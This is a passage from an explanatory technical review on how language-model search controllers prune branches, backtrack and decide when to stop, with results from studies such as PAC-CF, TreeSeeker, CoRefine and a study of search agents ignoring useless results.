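In the earlier Game of 24 example, the only position that could still reach 24 scored 76, behind two dead ends that scored 82 and 80. Keeping only the top two would prune it, but a rule that keeps every position within a set distance of the top score would retain it if that distance were at least 82 − 76 = 6 points.

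To choose the cutoff, Qian and colleagues follow these steps for each controller and type of task:

1. Run the original controller on a set of practice tasks, without the new pruning rule. Score every candidate four times and record the averages.
2. After each run, use a checker to find which candidates led to a correct solution.
3. At every frontier with a valid candidate, subtract the score of the best valid candidate from the top score. If a valid candidate is in the lead, the gap is zero.
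4. Keep only the largest gap from each task.
5. Collect 60 of these gaps, sort them from smallest to largest, and use the 58th as the cutoff.

Statisticians call this conformal calibration. If a new task comes from the same source as the practice tasks, its largest gap is equally likely to take any of the 61 places when ranked with the practice gaps. The chance that it is no larger than the 58th-smallest practice gap is therefore at least 58/61, or about 95.1%.

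Using the largest gap from each task means that the 95% applies to a whole run rather than to each decision.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the scoring model, the cutoffs for the Game of 24 ranged from 20 to 50 out of 100, depending on the controller. All of them would keep the valid position in the example, but also the two dead ends. The method avoids pruning valid branches in large part by pruning less overall.

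### What the guarantee covers

For a new task of the same kind, the guarantee is at least a 95% probability that the cutoff would keep at least one valid candidate at every frontier in the original controller's run. It applies only if at least one frontier in that run has a valid candidate. The cutoff may still prune the best candidate, and the controller may still choose an invalid one.

Qian and colleagues used saved Game of 24 runs to check how often four controllers (search programs built around the same language model) pruned the branch that held the answer.

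| Controller | All candidates pruned | Valid candidates pruned | Runs that kept a valid candidate throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCT-MCTS | 13.3% | 9.7% | 97 of 100 |
| ToolChain* | 12.9% | 12.3% | 93 of 97 |
| LATS | 8.2% | 1.5% | 95 of 95 |
| LevinTS | 4.6% | 7.3% | 75 of 80 |

One further LATS run couldn't be resolved. The rule pruned valid candidates almost as often as candidates in general for ToolChain*, and more often for LevinTS, so the scores were poor at distinguishing valid candidates from invalid ones in these two cases. Most runs could still reach the answer because the loose cutoff usually left another valid candidate in place. A puzzle with only one route to the answer would have no other valid candidate to fall back on.

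Since the guarantee doesn't cover live runs under the new rule, the researchers counted losses in those runs separately. With up to 100 model requests per task, 461 of 473 Game of 24 runs kept a valid candidate at every frontier that had one. So did 494 of 495 runs on Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking planning problems. These are the study's most encouraging figures on wrongful pruning, but they come from tasks with exact rules.

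The cutoff also has to be recalculated for each new scoring model. When Ministral-3-14B did the scoring, the Game of 24 cutoffs rose to between 45 and 85 points, and two of the Blocksworld cutoffs reached 90. On a 100-point scale, a rule that prunes only candidates more than 90 points behind the leader prunes almost nothing. Calibration can show that an evaluator is too weak to use for pruning, but it doesn't improve the evaluator.

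The clinic manager would struggle to use the method, because calibrating it requires dozens of past investigations in which someone knows which lines of inquiry could have led to the answer, including the ones the model dropped.

### Results at different budgets

The researchers compared five controllers with and without PAC-CF on the Game of 24, Blocksworld and GTA, a test of planning with software tools. The table shows the average change in performance across the controllers, in percentage points.

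| Requests allowed per task | Game of 24 | Blocksworld | GTA | Average (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.0 | +3.0 | +1.2 | +1.1 (0.3 to 1.9) |
| 200 | −1.0 | +2.2 | +1.2 | +0.8 (0.04 to 1.6) |
| 300 | −1.6 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +0.4 (−0.4 to 1.2) |
| 500 | −1.8 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +0.2 (−0.6 to 1.0) |

PAC-CF also cut the number of model requests by 6% to 9%. The average gain in performance shrank as the budget grew, probably because dropping dead branches helps less when a search has plenty of requests to explore them. On the Game of 24, the losses at 300 and 500 requests were larger than chance would easily explain.

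Most of the gain came from one controller, ToolTree, which already pruned by keeping a fixed number of candidates. Replacing that rule with PAC-CF raised ToolTree's performance by an average of 4.4 points, with gains of 9 on Blocksworld and 7 on GTA but a loss of 3 on the Game of 24. The average change for the other controllers went from +0.3 points at 100 requests to −0.9 at 500. PAC-CF seems most useful as a replacement for a cruder pruning rule. For a controller that doesn't already prune in that way, it mainly saves some computation and sometimes slightly lowers accuracy.

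Pruning more aggressively risks lowering the success rate. With Ministral-3-14B as the evaluator, the researchers also tried cutoffs with a 90% guarantee instead of 95%. On Blocksworld with 500 requests, the 90% cutoffs reduced the number of tokens by 23% but lowered the success rate by 7.8 points. The 95% cutoffs lowered it by only 0.4 points but saved almost no tokens.

### Removing duplicates instead

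A controller can also save work without deciding which branches are bad. In *EquivPruner*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to recognise when two proposed steps in a mathematical solution are the same step in different words. The search then keeps only one of them. If the model is right, the search loses nothing, because the remaining step can be continued in the same ways.

With a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, this cut token use by 48% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, while accuracy rose from 96.4% to 96.6%. On the harder MATH problems, it cut token use by 31% and accuracy rose from 83.4% to 84.0%. The largest accuracy loss in the main tests was 0.3 points, for a smaller model on GSM8K. The token savings are several times larger than those from PAC-CF, although the tasks and search methods differ. The savings depend on how repetitive the branches are,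 and the five open questions in the clinic example have no duplicates to remove.

### How accurate does the judge have to be?

*When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) examines how good a model's judgement must be before a search that relies on it is worth running. CodeLlama-13B wrote database queries and short programs for school mathematics problems. The study compared tree search with re-ranking, which picks the highest-scoring of several complete answers.

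To control the quality of the scores, they built an artificial judge that knew the correct answers. The judge computed the true score s for each candidate, then returned s with a chosen probability and 1 − s otherwise. At a probability of 0.8, for example, the judge was right at most 80% of the time.

Re-ranking improved steadily as the judge became more accurate. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the judge's accuracy was 80% or lower, but improved sharply at 90% and began to overtake it. With a perfect judge, tree search answered 76.2% of the questions in Spider, one of the database sets, compared with 71.0% for re-ranking. Tree search also took at least 10 to 20 times as long.

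The threshold is probably high partly because tree search gives the judge more chances to make a damaging mistake. If a judge with 90% accuracy scores five wrong programs, it marks at least one as correct 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). Tree search repeats this scoring at every step and gives each step the highest score among the programs that grow from it.

The researchers then measured how often real models gave the correct program in a pair the higher score.

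| Judge | Spider (databases) | Bird (harder databases) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, shown the results of running the program | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

As a judge, GPT-4 Turbo exceeded 90% accuracy only on the school mathematics, and it was too expensive to use in the full search tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached about 90% on the database questions once it could see what each query returned. But tree search with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge scored about the same as re-ranking, with 66.0% versus 67.0% on Spider and 22.7% versus 22.3% on Bird.

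A score of 90% on a fixed set of pairs was not enough. The artificial judge made mistakes at random, but a real one tends to repeat its mistakes, and the search keeps producing new programs that may trigger them again. Chen and colleagues examined 28 Spider questions that re-ranking got right and tree search got wrong. In 17 of them, the judge had scored a wrong program above a correct one. They also observed that once a wrong partial program received a high score, the search hardly explored anything else, which has much the same effect as pruning the correct branch.

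### Have newer models crossed that line?

The closest repeat of this test is *When Reasoning Beats Scale* (Anjum, 2025), which used a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same Spider questions. The model picked the better program 51% of the time by itself, and 78% of the time when the software first removed programs that failed to run. The study tested re-ranking but not tree search, so it can't show whether the 90% threshold still holds.

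Tests of stronger models use different tasks and measures. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on pairs of successful and failed attempts at command-line tasks. The model scored the successful attempt higher in about 75% of pairs, or 78% when the researchers combined scores for three criteria. This was accurate enough to be useful for re-ranking, where choosing among five attempts by GPT-5.5 raised the success rate from 83.1% to 86.5%, though a perfect choice would have reached 92.1%. A judge can therefore be accurate enough to help choose among finished attempts and still make far too many errors to prune branches at every step.

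Other studies report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct work that the judge accepts and the share of incorrect work that it rejects. Guessing scores 50%. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller models on olympiad-level proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average, 87.7%. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests judges of long computer tasks. GPT-5.5 with tools to inspect the run had the best result, 80.9%.

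A judge's average accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, accepting wrong work and rejecting correct work, and the second matters more for pruning. Naik and colleagues found that the wording of the prompt can greatly change how often it happens. A prompt that demanded strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points, largely because it led the model to reject correct proofs. A developer who used a similar prompt to make a controller more careful might cause it to prune far more viable branches.

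The newest models can still do badly on difficult cases. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured how often models reviewing code accepted wrong work and rejected correct work. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 7.8% of the correct work but accepted 77.0% of the wrong work. GPT-6 Astra rejected 58.4% of the correct work and accepted 40.4% of the wrong work. If they made pruning decisions with the same error rates, Claude would keep most wrong branches, and GPT-6 Astra would prune correct and wrong branches at almost the same rate. Nearly all ten models scored close to chance, which suggests the test is unusually hard, so these rates probably overstate errors on routine work.

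Current models therefore exceed 90% on easy material, as GPT-4 Turbo already did on school mathematics in 2024, but they don't do so reliably on hard material. None of these newer studies repeated the experiment with an adjustable judge. The threshold may have changed, because it was measured with a weak model writing the programs. A stronger model would give the search fewer wrong candidates to reject.

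These accuracy figures also describe finished work, but a controller usually prunes before the work is complete. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, the correlation between a trained scorer's ratings and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 when the ratings were made near the end of a solution, but only 0.37 ten steps earlier. Kwok and colleagues scored command-line attempts as they progressed and found that scores tended to rise with each step, even in attempts that failed. The rank correlation between step number and score was 0.77 for failed attempts and 0.85 for successful ones. A controller that pruned only when the score stopped rising would keep many failing branches, while one that pruned early would rely on the scores when they are least accurate.

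## Does it backtrack at the right moment?

Suppose the clinic model has read three months of overtime records without finding anything that explains the longer waits. It can read a fourth month, or go back to its list of questions and start on the booking software. It may miss something in the next file if it backtracks too early, and it has less time for the schedule if it backtracks too late. Backtracking at the wrong time usually does less harm than a false prune because the model can return to the overtime records later, although on a fixed budget it may never do so.

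### Restoring a state or changing course in the text

An explicit controller backtracks by restoring an earlier state that the software has stored, such as the list of open questions or a copy of some files, and continuing the run from there. Designs differ in what they do with the abandoned work. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) has agents rewind their environment but keep what they learned on the abandoned branch. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) first has the model diagnose why a step failed. The diagnosis determines whether the system retries the step, adds a missing prerequisite as a new goal, or returns to the parent goal.

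When a reasoning model writes "wait, let me try another way", the failed attempt stays in the text and can influence everything the model writes afterwards, for better or worse. The software also does not record when the model backtracks, so researchers have to infer from the wording whether it changed course.

### TreeSeeker's counting rule

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TreeSeeker*, built an explicit controller for questions that require many web searches. A planning step splits each question into up to five goals and proposes up to five alternative paths to each, such as different sources. In every round, the model chooses which goals to work on and picks one of three modes for each:

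- Exploit: continue along the most promising path.
- Explore: try several uncertain paths in parallel.
- Backtrack: clear the accumulated notes on a path that is stuck.

The model rates each mode's value, uncertainty and risk as low (0), medium (1) or high (2). It then adds value and uncertainty, subtracts risk, and picks the mode with the highest score. Uncertainty raises the score because an uncertain path may reveal more.

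The prompt also forbids the model from backtracking on a path it has selected fewer than 8 times. From the eighth selection the model may backtrack if the path is stuck, and from the twelfth it must. A counter therefore mostly determines the timing, and the model's own judgement matters only between 8 and 11 selections. Read literally, the rule would also require backtracking on a path that was still producing evidence at its twelfth selection.

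But the rule only controls when the model clears its notes. The model can leave a path earlier by choosing to exploit a different one. When it backtracks, it replaces the notes with a warning of one to three sentences about what went wrong, but the path stays available and the model is prompted to try it again later. In the clinic example, the model might replace pages of notes on overtime with "the June file counts night shifts twice", and overtime would remain an open question.

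The researchers removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table shows average scores over three runs with GPT-5.2 on XBench-DeepSearch, a set of difficult search questions.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 56.3 |
| Without the ratings of value, uncertainty and risk | 52.0 |
| Without the latest raw results from each path | 51.3 |
| Without the explore and backtrack modes | 48.0 |

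These differences come from removing parts of the system, so they are evidence that the parts help. But the last version lacks both explore and backtrack. In the full system, the model chose explore 43.5% of the time and backtrack only 5.2%, so most of the 8.3-point loss may come from losing explore. Shi and colleagues don't report a version that lacks only backtracking, or one with limits other than 8 and 12. To test whether the returns came at the right time, they would need to continue the agent's runs from the same points with and without a return, as Shen and colleagues did for restarts.

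### CoRefine's confidence signals

Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*, describe CoRefine, a controller that never asks the model for a verdict on its own work. It reads the probabilities that the model assigned to possible tokens while writing a solution. For each position i in the text, it takes the 20 most probable tokens and calculates

Cᵢ = −(1/20) Σ log Pᵢ(j), summed over those 20 tokens.

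This value is high when the model puts almost all the probability on one token, because the other 19 then have tiny probabilities. CoRefine divides the finished solution into 16 stretches, averages the values in each, and passes the averages to a small separate network that picks an action. "Halt" accepts the answer, "rethink" has the model look for errors in its approach, and "alternative" has it try a completely different method. After either of the last two, the model begins a new attempt with a summary of the earlier ones, so CoRefine restarts the problem rather than returning to a saved midpoint.

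Reading the whole solution matters because early confidence can mislead. With Qwen3-32B, wrong solutions had higher average confidence than correct ones over the first 30% of the text (18.3 versus 17.9) but lower confidence over the last 30% (15.8 versus 17.0).

A version of CoRefine that branches into several attempts made 636 recorded decisions on 120 competition mathematics problems. The controller chose halt 45.3% of the time, alternative 34.6% and rethink 20.1%. The reported halt precision of 92.6% is measured per problem, not per decision. At least half of the attempts received a halt decision on 94 problems, and the system got 87 of those right. On the 111 problems where it stopped before reaching its search limit, it was right 83.8% of the time. On the hardest of the four competitions, halt precision was 80%, or 16 of 20.

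These figures may somewhat overstate the controller's performance. The four competitions have 120 problems in total, and Jin and colleagues trained the controller on solutions to 30% of them, so the analysis seems to include problems from the training data. The controller accepted wrong answers on seven of the 94 problems, although Jin and colleagues write that its caution leads to needless extra attempts but never to accepting a wrong answer.

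Halt precision doesn't show whether the decisions to try again were right. The evidence is especially weak for the choice between rethinking and switching methods. For many wrong solutions in the training data, no later attempt showed which action would have worked, so the researchers assigned the label with a rule based on the confidence pattern itself.

CoRefine averaged 2.7 attempts per problem, with mixed overall results. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it scored higher than a majority vote of 20 solutions on one competition (81.3% versus 72.6%) and lower on another (86.7% versus 91.3%).

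### Why a written "wait" is weak evidence

Jin and colleagues first tried to detect uncertainty from the text. This was unreliable because words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" were also common in correct solutions.

A model can also write "wait" just before it makes a mistake. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, asked a small reasoning model for the capital of Greece. When they made its reasoning begin with "The", it answered Athens at once. When they made it begin with "Okay", it identified Athens as the capital, then wrote "wait" and began to consider Thessaloniki. It gave Thessaloniki as its answer after several paragraphs and another "wait".

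Reversals that a model doesn't write down aren't reliably right either. Cui and Ye studied a model that reasons in internal states, and 52% of its reversals ended on the correct answer. Accuracy was 34% higher on questions where the model reversed than on those where it didn't. Reversing may not be the cause, because the questions that prompt a reversal may differ in other ways.

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) investigated what makes a model backtrack. They used conversations in which a model had to guess a hidden rule, and compared Qwen3-8B's internal activity before and after a response satisfied the rule. They used the difference as a signal of whether the model was on the right track. When the model worked on competition mathematics, this signal dropped just before words such as "wait" and "actually".

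The researchers then changed the signal directly. The model backtracked less often when they raised it and more often when they lowered it. This shows that the signal influences when the model backtracks, but the researchers didn't measure whether backtracking was the right decision.

The signal can also respond to things unrelated to the quality of the work. After Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", the signal rose when the models used that word. Asking these models to use that word in variable names made them write fewer explanatory comments in their code, as raising the signal directly did. Using a preferred word might also make a model less likely to reconsider a mistake, but the researchers didn't test this.

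### Too much on easy questions, too little on hard ones

Nguyen and colleagues also used forced openings to test whether models backtrack where it helps. They studied small models that DeepSeek had trained on a mixture of direct answers and answers with a lot of self-checking. Starting an answer with "Okay" tended to produce self-checking, while starting with "To" tended to produce a direct answer.

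On questions about capital cities, the models usually wrote long, self-questioning answers, and did better when the opening words of their answer led them to respond directly. On sums in unfamiliar number bases, they usually answered directly, and an opening that led them to check their work improved performance by up to 60%. For example, 66 + 50 in base 7 is 146. By default, an 8-billion-parameter model worked out the columns correctly but combined the digits wrongly and answered 116. When its answer started with "Okay", it did the sum in two ways and got 146 both times.

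The researchers changed only the opening, so it must have caused the differences. But the opening affects the length and style of the whole answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of backtracking. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones presumably hesitate less over simple facts such as the capital of Greece.

### Early repairs and late clusters

Backtracks are timed differently in correct and incorrect solutions. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) used Qwen3-8B to generate 6,000 solutions, 100 for each of 60 problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition. They then had the same model, with its reasoning turned off, score how clearly each line was a backtrack. They counted two or more backtracks as a cluster if each began within 500 words of the one before.

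The table shows the results for fairly clear backtracks. The ranges cover two cutoffs for what counts as one.

| | 2024, correct | 2024, wrong | 2025, correct | 2025, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions with at least one backtrack | 77–80% | 98–99% | 81–84% | 98–99% |
| Median position of the first one | 2,500 words | 3,500 words | 2,100 words | 3,500 words |
| Share of lines in the last twentieth that are backtracks | about 2% | about 10% | about 1% | about 5% |
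| Average number of clusters | 1.2 | 3.9–4.0 | 1.3–1.4 | 3.3–3.4 |

Most correct solutions contained a backtrack, so a rule that treated any backtrack as a sign of failure would discard most of them. Backtracks usually came earlier in correct solutions than in wrong ones. Wrong solutions had more clusters of backtracks, and backtracks still occurred near the end. The differences were in the same direction in 11 other combinations of model and test set, though they were weaker on science questions with shorter solutions.

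These are correlations. A hard problem can cause both repeated reversals and a wrong answer, so the reversals may do no harm. Correct solutions may also contain few backtracks near the end because the model has already found the answer and is writing it up.

To test whether a controller could use the pattern, the researchers replayed the saved solutions and dropped those that looked likely to fail. At 2,000 words, the rule dropped 22% of the 2024 solutions and 27% of the 2025 ones. Accuracy went from 73.2% to 73.5% for 2024 and stayed at 64.5% for 2025, so dropping solutions at random would have done about as well. At 5,000 words, filtering lowered accuracy.

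Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report large gains at these depths, but they compare their rule with one that discards every solution longer than the limit, which is a very poor policy at 2,000 words. At 12,000 words their rule did raise accuracy, to 79.4% and 69.3%, but a simple 12,000-word limit reached 80.6% and 71.7%. The clusters seem to become informative only after much of the computation is done.

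### Abandoning good ideas

A model can also change course too soon, dropping a promising line of reasoning before exploring it properly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They studied two early open reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1, on difficult mathematics and science questions. On average, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than correct ones and contained 418% more switches of approach.

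That comparison alone doesn't show whether the model abandoned good ideas or searched without finding any because it didn't understand the problem. The researchers therefore split each wrong answer into separate lines of reasoning and had two other models, given the correct answer, judge each line. They counted a line as correct if either model was fully confident that it could lead to that answer. More than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one such line.

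The underthinking score is the fraction of a wrong answer's tokens that come after the first correct line of reasoning ends. In one example, that line ended after 411 of the 7,681 tokens the model wrote, so the score was 1 − 411/7,681 ≈ 0.95.

The 70% figure is uncertain because the judging method makes mistakes. In a check on 90 examples, it wrongly accepted 18% of the incorrect lines. If those errors were independent, a response with six incorrect lines and no correct one would have about a 70% chance of appearing to contain a correct line (1 − 0.818⁶). The response in the example had 25 lines. The errors are probably not independent, but the method may still considerably overstate how often the models abandoned a good idea.

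Stronger evidence comes from an intervention that made QwQ-32B-Preview less likely to produce words that introduce a new approach, such as "alternatively". The model's accuracy improved across the test sets without retraining, so at least some of the switches must have been harmful, although the result doesn't show which ones. *SmartSwitch* (2025) similarly treats hasty switches, rather than switching itself, as the problem. It also found that underthinking was more common on harder problems and in wrong answers, which is again a correlation.

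*SteadyThought* (2026) instead trains models to prefer finishing a promising line of reasoning over switching away from it. A line counts as promising if it can lead to the correct answer, but that can't be known when the model has to choose. If the training examples include only lines that would have worked, a model may also learn to persist with bad ones.

### Going back or starting afresh

Instead of backtracking, a system can make several independent attempts and keep one that works. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches using the same amount of compute. They tested them on Sudoku and CountDown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. For each game, they trained one model on records of a depth-first search, including dead ends and backtracking, and another on correct solutions alone. The first model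 searched within one long text, while the second made many short attempts and succeeded if any was right.

The same amount of compute can produce different total lengths of text. A model relates each new token to all the earlier ones, so this part of the compute grows with T(T + 1)/2 for a text of T tokens. One text of 4,096 tokens requires about 8.4 million of these comparisons, whereas eight texts of 512 tokens, which have the same combined length, require about 1.05 million in total.

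Backtracking did better than independent attempts on Sudoku but worse on CountDown. The researchers suspected the number of steps explained the difference, since their CountDown puzzles take three steps and their Sudoku boards have 50 to 60 empty cells. Backtracking keeps the correct steps before a mistake, while a fresh attempt has to repeat them. This should help more on Sudoku, where more steps mean more chances to make a mistake.

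To test this, Qin and colleagues changed the games. When they joined two CountDown puzzles into a longer one, the advantage of independent attempts shrank and sometimes reversed. When they filled in ten more Sudoku cells, the advantage of backtracking shrank for their 38-million-parameter model, but the result for a 17-million-parameter model was unclear. These results support the explanation, but the models were tiny and trained from scratch. The games also let a program recognise a correct attempt, while the clinic manager would have to choose among several diagnoses without such a check.

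Training also affected the result. The CountDown model that learned from search records copied the inefficient order of the original search. When the researchers left one step out of those records, the model performed about as well as independent attempts. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, helped it find better strategies, and it solved nearly 70% of the puzzles, compared with 57% for the search it had learned from.

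In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of backtracking in the training examples. Each example contained a fixed number of wrong turns, each followed by a return. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with one attempt per problem. Arc-1D, the easiest of the three tasks, involves finding the rule that transforms a row of cells.

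| Backtracks in each training example | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 38.6% | 11.8% |
| One | 92.1% | 59.4% | 20.8% |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 89.3% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 91.4% | 31.4% | 28.0% |

Practice at backtracking helped on Countdown here, but Qin and colleagues found independent attempts better on a similar game. The two results are compatible, because a model with only one attempt can't recover from a mistake by starting again. The best amount of practice depended on the task, and the model did worse at Countdown after examples with three backtracks each than after examples with none. Training could also be unstable. A 3-billion-parameter version solved 28.9% of the Sudoku puzzles after examples with five backtracks, but none after examples with one or ten.

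## Does it stop questioning when the answers no longer help?

Another question, search or file is worthwhile only if the expected improvement in the final answer outweighs the time, effort or money it takes. Language models can apply this rule when someone gives them the right numbers, but in most tests they stop for other reasons, such as a deadline, or continue until their budget runs out.

### What one more question is worth

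Suppose the clinic model has two explanations left. It gives the booking software a 70% chance of being the cause and the nurse's departure 30%. It could ask the receptionist whether patients often arrive for the same slot. It estimates a 60% chance of a "yes", which would raise the booking software's chance to 90%. A "no" would lower it to 40% and make the nurse's departure the more likely cause, at 60%.

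If the model answers now, it blames the software and is right 70% of the time. If it asks first, it blames the software after a "yes" and the nurse's departure after a "no", and is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 78%. With M as the harm of a wrong diagnosis and c as the cost of the question, the model should ask when

M × (expected chance of being right after asking − chance of being right now) > c.

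In the earlier example, a wrong diagnosis did 50 units of harm, so this question is worth 0.08 × 50 = 4 units of effort.

The receptionist says yes. The model could now ask the software supplier. It estimates an 80% chance that the reply would raise its confidence in a software fault from 90% to 95%, and a 20% chance that the reply would lower it to 70%. It would diagnose a software fault either way, so its chance of being right is 90% whether or not it asks, and the question is worth nothing. This calculation looks only one question ahead. Two questions that are worthless separately can be worth asking together if two replies that lower the model's confidence would change the diagnosis.

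### Supplying the probabilities

The rule needs probabilities, and models estimate their own chances poorly. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) estimated the probabilities separately and put them in the model's prompt.

The simplest test was a game with a prize in one of three boxes. The model could check boxes before choosing one, but each check shrank the prize. Suppose the boxes have a 60%, 30% and 10% chance of holding the prize. If each check halves the prize, guessing immediately wins 0.60 of the original prize on average, while checking the likeliest box first wins only 0.45. If each check leaves 80% of the prize, checking up to two boxes wins 0.74, so checking is better.

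The small reasoning model Qwen3-8B played 100 such games. When it knew the cost of checking but not the probabilities, it matched the researchers' reference strategy in 23% of games. With the probabilities in the prompt, it matched the strategy in 94%, and its average reward rose from 0.476 to 0.625. With its reasoning turned off, it matched in only 20% even when it had the probabilities. No player could follow the strategy reliably without the probabilities, so the jump to 94% doesn't mean that the model's judgement improved. It means that a small model can do the cost–benefit arithmetic once it has the numbers. (The strategy, which guesses as soon as one box's chance exceeds the share of the prize left by a check, isn't always the best. With chances of 40%, 30% and 30% and checks that halve the prize, it would check and win 0.35 on average, while guessing at once wins 0.40.)

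In realistic tasks, someone has to estimate the probabilities behind the decision. Ding and colleagues gave a model factual questions that it could answer from memory or after one search, with a penalty for searching that varied between questions. They asked the model how confident it was and adjusted its stated confidence using its accuracy on other questions, which cut the expected calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. The model then searched more when the penalty was small and less when it was large, but its average reward rose only from 0.283 to 0.293.

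The third task was to extract an answer from a data file of unknown format. The model could test the format first or run its code straight away. A small program predicted the format from the file's name. These predictions raised the reward from 0.229 to 0.240 without further training, and from 0.259 to 0.268 for models trained on the task. Without them, even the trained model always tested first, whatever the relative penalties for testing and running code. The estimates made the model more sensitive to these penalties, but the gain in reward was small in both realistic tasks.

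In *ProbMedTOD*, Saley, Gurnani and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in simulated medical interviews. They built a Bayesian network, a model of how risk factors, diseases and symptoms make one another more or less likely, and used it to update the probability of each disease after every reply. On one set of cases, Qwen3-8B ranked the correct disease first 48% of the time with these probabilities and 37% without them. Using them only to choose questions gave 38%, so most of the gain came from using them in the final diagnosis. Larger models hardly benefited. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67% with the probabilities and 70% without them. The interviewing model also decided when it had enough evidence, but the researchers didn't score that decision separately.

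### Recognising a failed source

Some stopping decisions need no careful estimates. If a search tool has returned five irrelevant results in a row, a sixth search with the same tool is probably a waste. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, the October 2026 study that replaced search results with unrelated paragraphs, Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents act on this. The agents had up to eight actions per question, and the researchers recorded three things after each result:

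- The agent's judgement: on a copy of the conversation that the agent never saw again, they asked whether the latest result was useful or useless.
- Its beliefs: on another copy, they asked for its chance of success if it continued and if it answered now.
- Its action: whether it then searched again or answered.

Across the seven models, agents correctly called a failing source's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most also usually recognised a paragraph with the needed facts when they first retrieved one, so they weren't simply calling everything useless. The exceptions were Qwen2.5-7B, which recognised only 57% of these paragraphs, and Search-R1, a model trained to search, which called most real results useless.

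Yet after five useless judgements in a row, five of the seven models answered at most 7% of questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292. On the rest, the models kept searching until their budget ran out, and the unanswered questions counted as wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one, but when the software forced it to answer there, it got 114 right.

The agents' beliefs don't explain the delay. Llama-3.1-8B reported a better chance of success if it answered than if it continued at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them. This is partly excusable because the basic prompt didn't mention the eight-action limit or say that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so Zhang and colleagues also tested prompts that did.

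### A comparison at the same step

An agent's tendency to stop after long runs of useless results isn't enough to show that the evidence causes it to stop. A longer run also takes more steps, so an agent that always answers at step six would seem to respond to the evidence.

Zhang and colleagues therefore compared histories of equal length. In one, the agent had judged every result useless. In the other, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The contrast Δ is the difference in how often the agent answers:

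Δ = P(answer | all results judged useless) − P(answer | latest useless, an earlier one useful).

If an agent answers after four results in 30% of the first kind of history and 10% of the second, Δ is +0.20. An agent that always stops at a fixed step or at the deadline gets zero. A negative Δ means the agent answers more often when it has found something useful. That can be sensible, so a negative Δ alone doesn't prove that the agent ignores useless results. A separate analysis therefore estimated the effect of each additional judgement that a result was useless. For the three smallest models, each one lowered the chance of answering by one or two percentage points, when it should have raised that chance.

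The researchers then tried several ways of getting agents to stop. The table shows Δ and the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the six patterns of tool failure and recovery.

| What changed | Δ across the open models | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.11 to −0.02 | 19.2% | 26.3% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 to +0.01 | 21.3% | 26.9% | 42.3% | 51.7% |
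| Permission and a stated budget | −0.20 to 0.00 | 32.8% | 31.2% | 46.4% | 58.1% |
| Permission and a stated stopping rule | −0.31 to +0.09 | 20.6% | 26.7% | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| A displayed count of useless results | −0.24 to −0.14 | 36.0% | 26.6% | 42.6% | not tested |
| An enforced stopping rule | +0.33 to +0.37 | 23.7% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 57.2% |

Permission to stop made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, but at the wrong times. When the source would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions. Stating the budget raised success for every model, mainly because agents answered before the deadline instead of not answering at all. When the source was failing, the three smaller models gave 51% to 79% of their answers at the last permitted action.

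Under the stated rule, agents had to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it in part, while the two other Qwen models answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. The three models tested with a running count displayed at every step, along with a prompt to weigh their options, still didn't stop in response to the count, so losing count was not the problem.

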